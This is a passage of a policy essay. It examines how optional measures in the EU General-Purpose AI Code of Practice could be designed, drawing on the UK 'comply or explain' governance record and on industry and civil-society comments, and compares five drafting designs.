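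The method seems to change conduct. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 against eight provisions. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91%. The largest increases were for two provisions that were new or stricter in the Combined Code. The share of companies limiting directors' contracts to one year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since the collapse of Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 also drew attention to how companies were run.

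The explanations were much weaker. Companies gave no reason for about 17% of their departures, although the code required one. Most of the reasons they did give were not specific to the company. Reuters, for example, wrote in 1999 that it considered a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a better explanation in 2002, arguing that longer notice periods helped to protect its intellectual property. Shareholders seemed not to care how good the explanations were, even though investment returns among the companies that departed from the code varied significantly with the quality of their explanations.

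Twenty years later, the quality of explanations is still a problem. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the UK code, reviews a sample of company reports every year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) includes a typical weak explanation, in which a company justified not having an external board review by saying it had used an anonymous questionnaire. The FRC wanted to know when the last external review took place, why there was none that year, whether the company planned another and what the questionnaire found. In a stronger example, a company explained that its board had changed so much over three years that an external review would have been of little use.

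According to the same document, the number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. Some of the fall probably came from a provision on executive pensions. Many companies used to depart from it, but only three did in 2025. The number rose to 39 out of 100 in 2026, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). That was the first review under a revised code, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. The FRC described the quality of explanations as "inconsistent".

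Few departures may mean that companies agree with a code, or that they are afraid to depart from it. KPMG's *Moving away from ‘comply or else’* (2024) reported that many people thought the UK system had become "comply or else". One company surveyed by Board Agenda (2018) complained that outsiders always described a justified departure as a failure to respect the code. The UK regulator, the FRC, has tried to counter this by urging investors and their advisers to support the flexible approach (FRC, 2024) and by describing clear explanations as "just as valid as compliance" (FRC, 2025).

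Comply or explain also depends on who reads the explanations. Shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, yet even they often paid little attention. A photographer who reads why an AI company has not published a copyright summary has much less influence. The AI Office has more influence, but if it reads the explanations, companies might comply just to avoid its questions, and the step would no longer be optional in practice.

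### Will recommendations turn into duties?

In their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, model providers asked the drafters to separate the measures that count towards legal compliance from those that are only encouraged. They also feared that signing would commit them to guidance that the AI Office had not yet written, and that preambles would bring non-binding recitals into their commitments. Other industry groups raised broader objections, including a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025) warning that the Code could create legal uncertainty and discourage companies from taking part.

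The providers accepted optional content as a compromise when it replaced a requirement, but much less readily when it added a new expectation. In the same paper, they asked for several requirements to become optional. They wanted the drafters to delete the measure on lawful access to training data or "simply" encourage it, and to encourage external risk assessments only when a provider lacked expertise and could not show that its model added no risk.

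Some of the fear may come from unclear drafting. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), an industry association's statement on the final Code, criticised "specific requirements for search engines" as outside the Act's remit. But the provision on search indexes encourages action but does not require it. The association either misread it or expected its members to feel obliged to follow it anyway.

The fear has little legal basis, since a signatory may decline an encouragement without penalty and need not accept a revised text. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out, as the complaints about "comply or else" suggest.

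A promise never to turn an encouragement into a commitment would go too far, because it would remove most of the benefit of trying out a new safeguard. In the example above, the €18 million gain comes from requiring the safeguard once it has proved effective. Companies can reasonably ask to know in advance what evidence would justify making it a requirement, and to be free to decline the safeguard until then.

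eco, a German internet industry association, took a stricter view when commenting on the third draft. It argued that any amendments or supplements to the Code should go through a legislative procedure, because the AI Act already represented a democratic balance of interests. This is a good argument against using a code to extend the law. It is much weaker against updating technical advice, for which Article 56 already provides a procedure. The AI Act itself took three years from proposal to adoption, and advice on testing could be out of date by the time lawmakers approved it.

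### Will companies ignore what is optional?

Civil society groups worry that companies will do only what they must. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, welcomed some changes in the third draft of the Code but complained that its copyright transparency obligations were "watered-down". In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights organisation CDT criticised the same draft for limiting the assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

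ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the final text's treatment of fundamental rights, which earlier drafts had handled as secondary. But it objected that providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and it criticised the exceptions to external evaluation. A company can avoid this evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. ALLAI pointed out that models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how.

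The conditions for using an option partly address this objection. A company that claims its model is similarly safe must meet conditions that the AI Office can check, and the condition on new ways for the risk to arise should cover new kinds of use. Encouragements have no such conditions, so the objection is stronger against them, especially since there is little evidence that including an encouragement in a code makes companies follow it.

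If the Act does not require a step and companies would refuse to sign a code that required it, the realistic alternative to an encouragement is silence. An encouragement at least gives customers and journalists something specific to ask about. The critics sometimes compare an encouragement with the requirement they wanted. That comparison is fair where the drafters could have kept a requirement, as with the second draft's commitment to publish a copyright summary. A summary costs little and carries little technical risk, so there was not much to learn from making it optional.

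Drafters also have less reason to leave a step optional if most companies already take it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, observed that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing safety practices and earlier voluntary promises, and saw considerable value in making these a shared standard. Careful companies have to change almost nothing to meet such a requirement, and it stops the others from undercutting them. If the code only encouraged these practices, the least careful companies could carry on as before.

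### Does flexible text last longer?

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts said they wanted a "future-proof" Code that would suit models released in 2025 and later. They had already warned in the second draft that fixed requirements could become outdated.

Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe the difficulty as a choice between rules that soon become obsolete and rules so vague that companies do not know how to comply. (Prović works at the AI Office but was not writing on its behalf.) They want the Office to update the Code's technical provisions on a "regular, predictable cadence". Drafters could then write precise requirements without expecting them to last for ever, and companies would know what they had to do until the next update and when it was due.

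Regular updates to a code also have drawbacks. Drafters must consult widely, companies must decide whether to sign again, and engineers may have to change procedures they have only just introduced. Annual updates might make sense for a list of tests, but not for the rules on who in a company is responsible for risk.

Binding wording can also survive technical change. A commitment to use state-of-the-art methods still binds the company as those methods improve, but someone has to work out what "state-of-the-art" currently means. ALLAI had complained that earlier drafts used such phrases without guidance on methods or benchmarks, and found the final Code better in this respect. Drafters can make the phrase easier to interpret by combining a firm commitment with examples that a signatory may ignore, as they did for safety mitigations in Measure 5.1.

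### Five designs compared

Several drafting changes could reduce the uncertainty that optional content causes while keeping its advantages. Each would take some effort, but little compared with evaluating an advanced model.

| Design | Uncertainty it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed verbs | Whether a signatory may skip a step | Careful drafting, since a bad definition affects every measure |
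| Stated reasons for optional status | What would have to change before the step became mandatory | Drafters must agree on the reasons, and companies may use them in disputes |
| Comply or explain | What each company does, and why | Regular reporting, stock phrases and pressure to comply |
| A review date with criteria | When the status may change, and on what evidence | Staff time, and a motive to avoid or influence the trial |
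| A statement that non-adoption will not count against a signatory | Whether declining has a hidden penalty | Possibly lower uptake |

Giving "will", "encouraged" and "may" one fixed meaning each takes the least work, and every code should do it. A company can then separate required steps from optional ones without a lawyer, though it can't learn from the definitions whether an encouraged step is worth taking.

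Companies can plan better when drafters explain why a measure is optional. If the reason is that the tools are immature, as with forensic detection, companies should expect drafters to reconsider whether to require it. If the reason is a limit in the Act, as with marking by model developers, they need not. A sentence giving the reason beside each optional measure would save readers from searching the drafting history. However, drafters may disagree about the reason, and a company could argue that a measure should stay optional because the stated reason still applies.

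"Comply or explain" would mainly help the public. It would show, for instance, whether a company that publishes no model documentation had considered doing so. The reporting burden would be small, because the GPAI Code's five encouragements and 21 full signatories would produce at most 105 explanations per round. The drafters could ask for the five points in the Commission's 2014 Recommendation to avoid the stock phrases common in corporate governance. The duty to explain would itself need to be a commitment, and some companies would object that the AI Act does not require it.

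Comply or explain suits steps that will probably work for most companies. Suppose it raised uptake of the invented safeguard from 30% to 80%. If the safeguard had a 30% chance of working, its average value would fall from €15 million to €10 million, because more companies would pay for something that would probably fail. If it had a 50% chance, its average value would rise from €33 million to €38 million. These figures exclude the cost of writing and reading the explanations.

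A review date with criteria addresses the largest weakness of encouragements, that nobody may ever look at the results. The AI Office has promised regular reviews, but companies also need to know what it will look for. For forensic detection, the drafters could set a target of catching 95% of unmarked AI-generated pictures and wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of genuine ones. A newspaper that checked 100 unmarked AI pictures and 900 genuine ones with a tool that just met this target would get about 96 warnings, of which about one would be false. The review could turn the option into a commitment if affordable tools reached the target, or remove the option if they were still far from it after two reviews.

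Criteria of this kind can also distort the trial. Companies that dislike a measure may decline to test it, or report only the problems. Independent tests would reduce this risk, and the drafters could specify that a measure without enough evidence will be removed or tried again, never automatically promoted. They should also not rely on uptake alone, because companies may pass over a useful measure whose benefits go to the public and adopt a useless one because it is cheap.

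A statement on non-adoption would address the fear of hidden penalties most directly. For example, the AI Office could promise not to treat declining an encouraged step as evidence against a signatory or as a reason to inspect it more closely. The nearest model is the FRC's assurance about explanations, although that covers only companies that explain themselves.

Such a statement would have to be narrow. If a company declined to offer forensic detection, the AI Office should still be able to support action against it for weak watermarks, because effective marking is a duty under the Act. The statement also could not bind a court or stop a customer from choosing a more open supplier. It might lower uptake, since some companies follow recommendations only because they are unsure whether they may refuse. In the example, the trial would be just as valuable with only one provider in ten taking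 part, provided that one provider's experience was enough to show whether the safeguard worked. If no providers took part, the encouragement would again be worth no more than silence.
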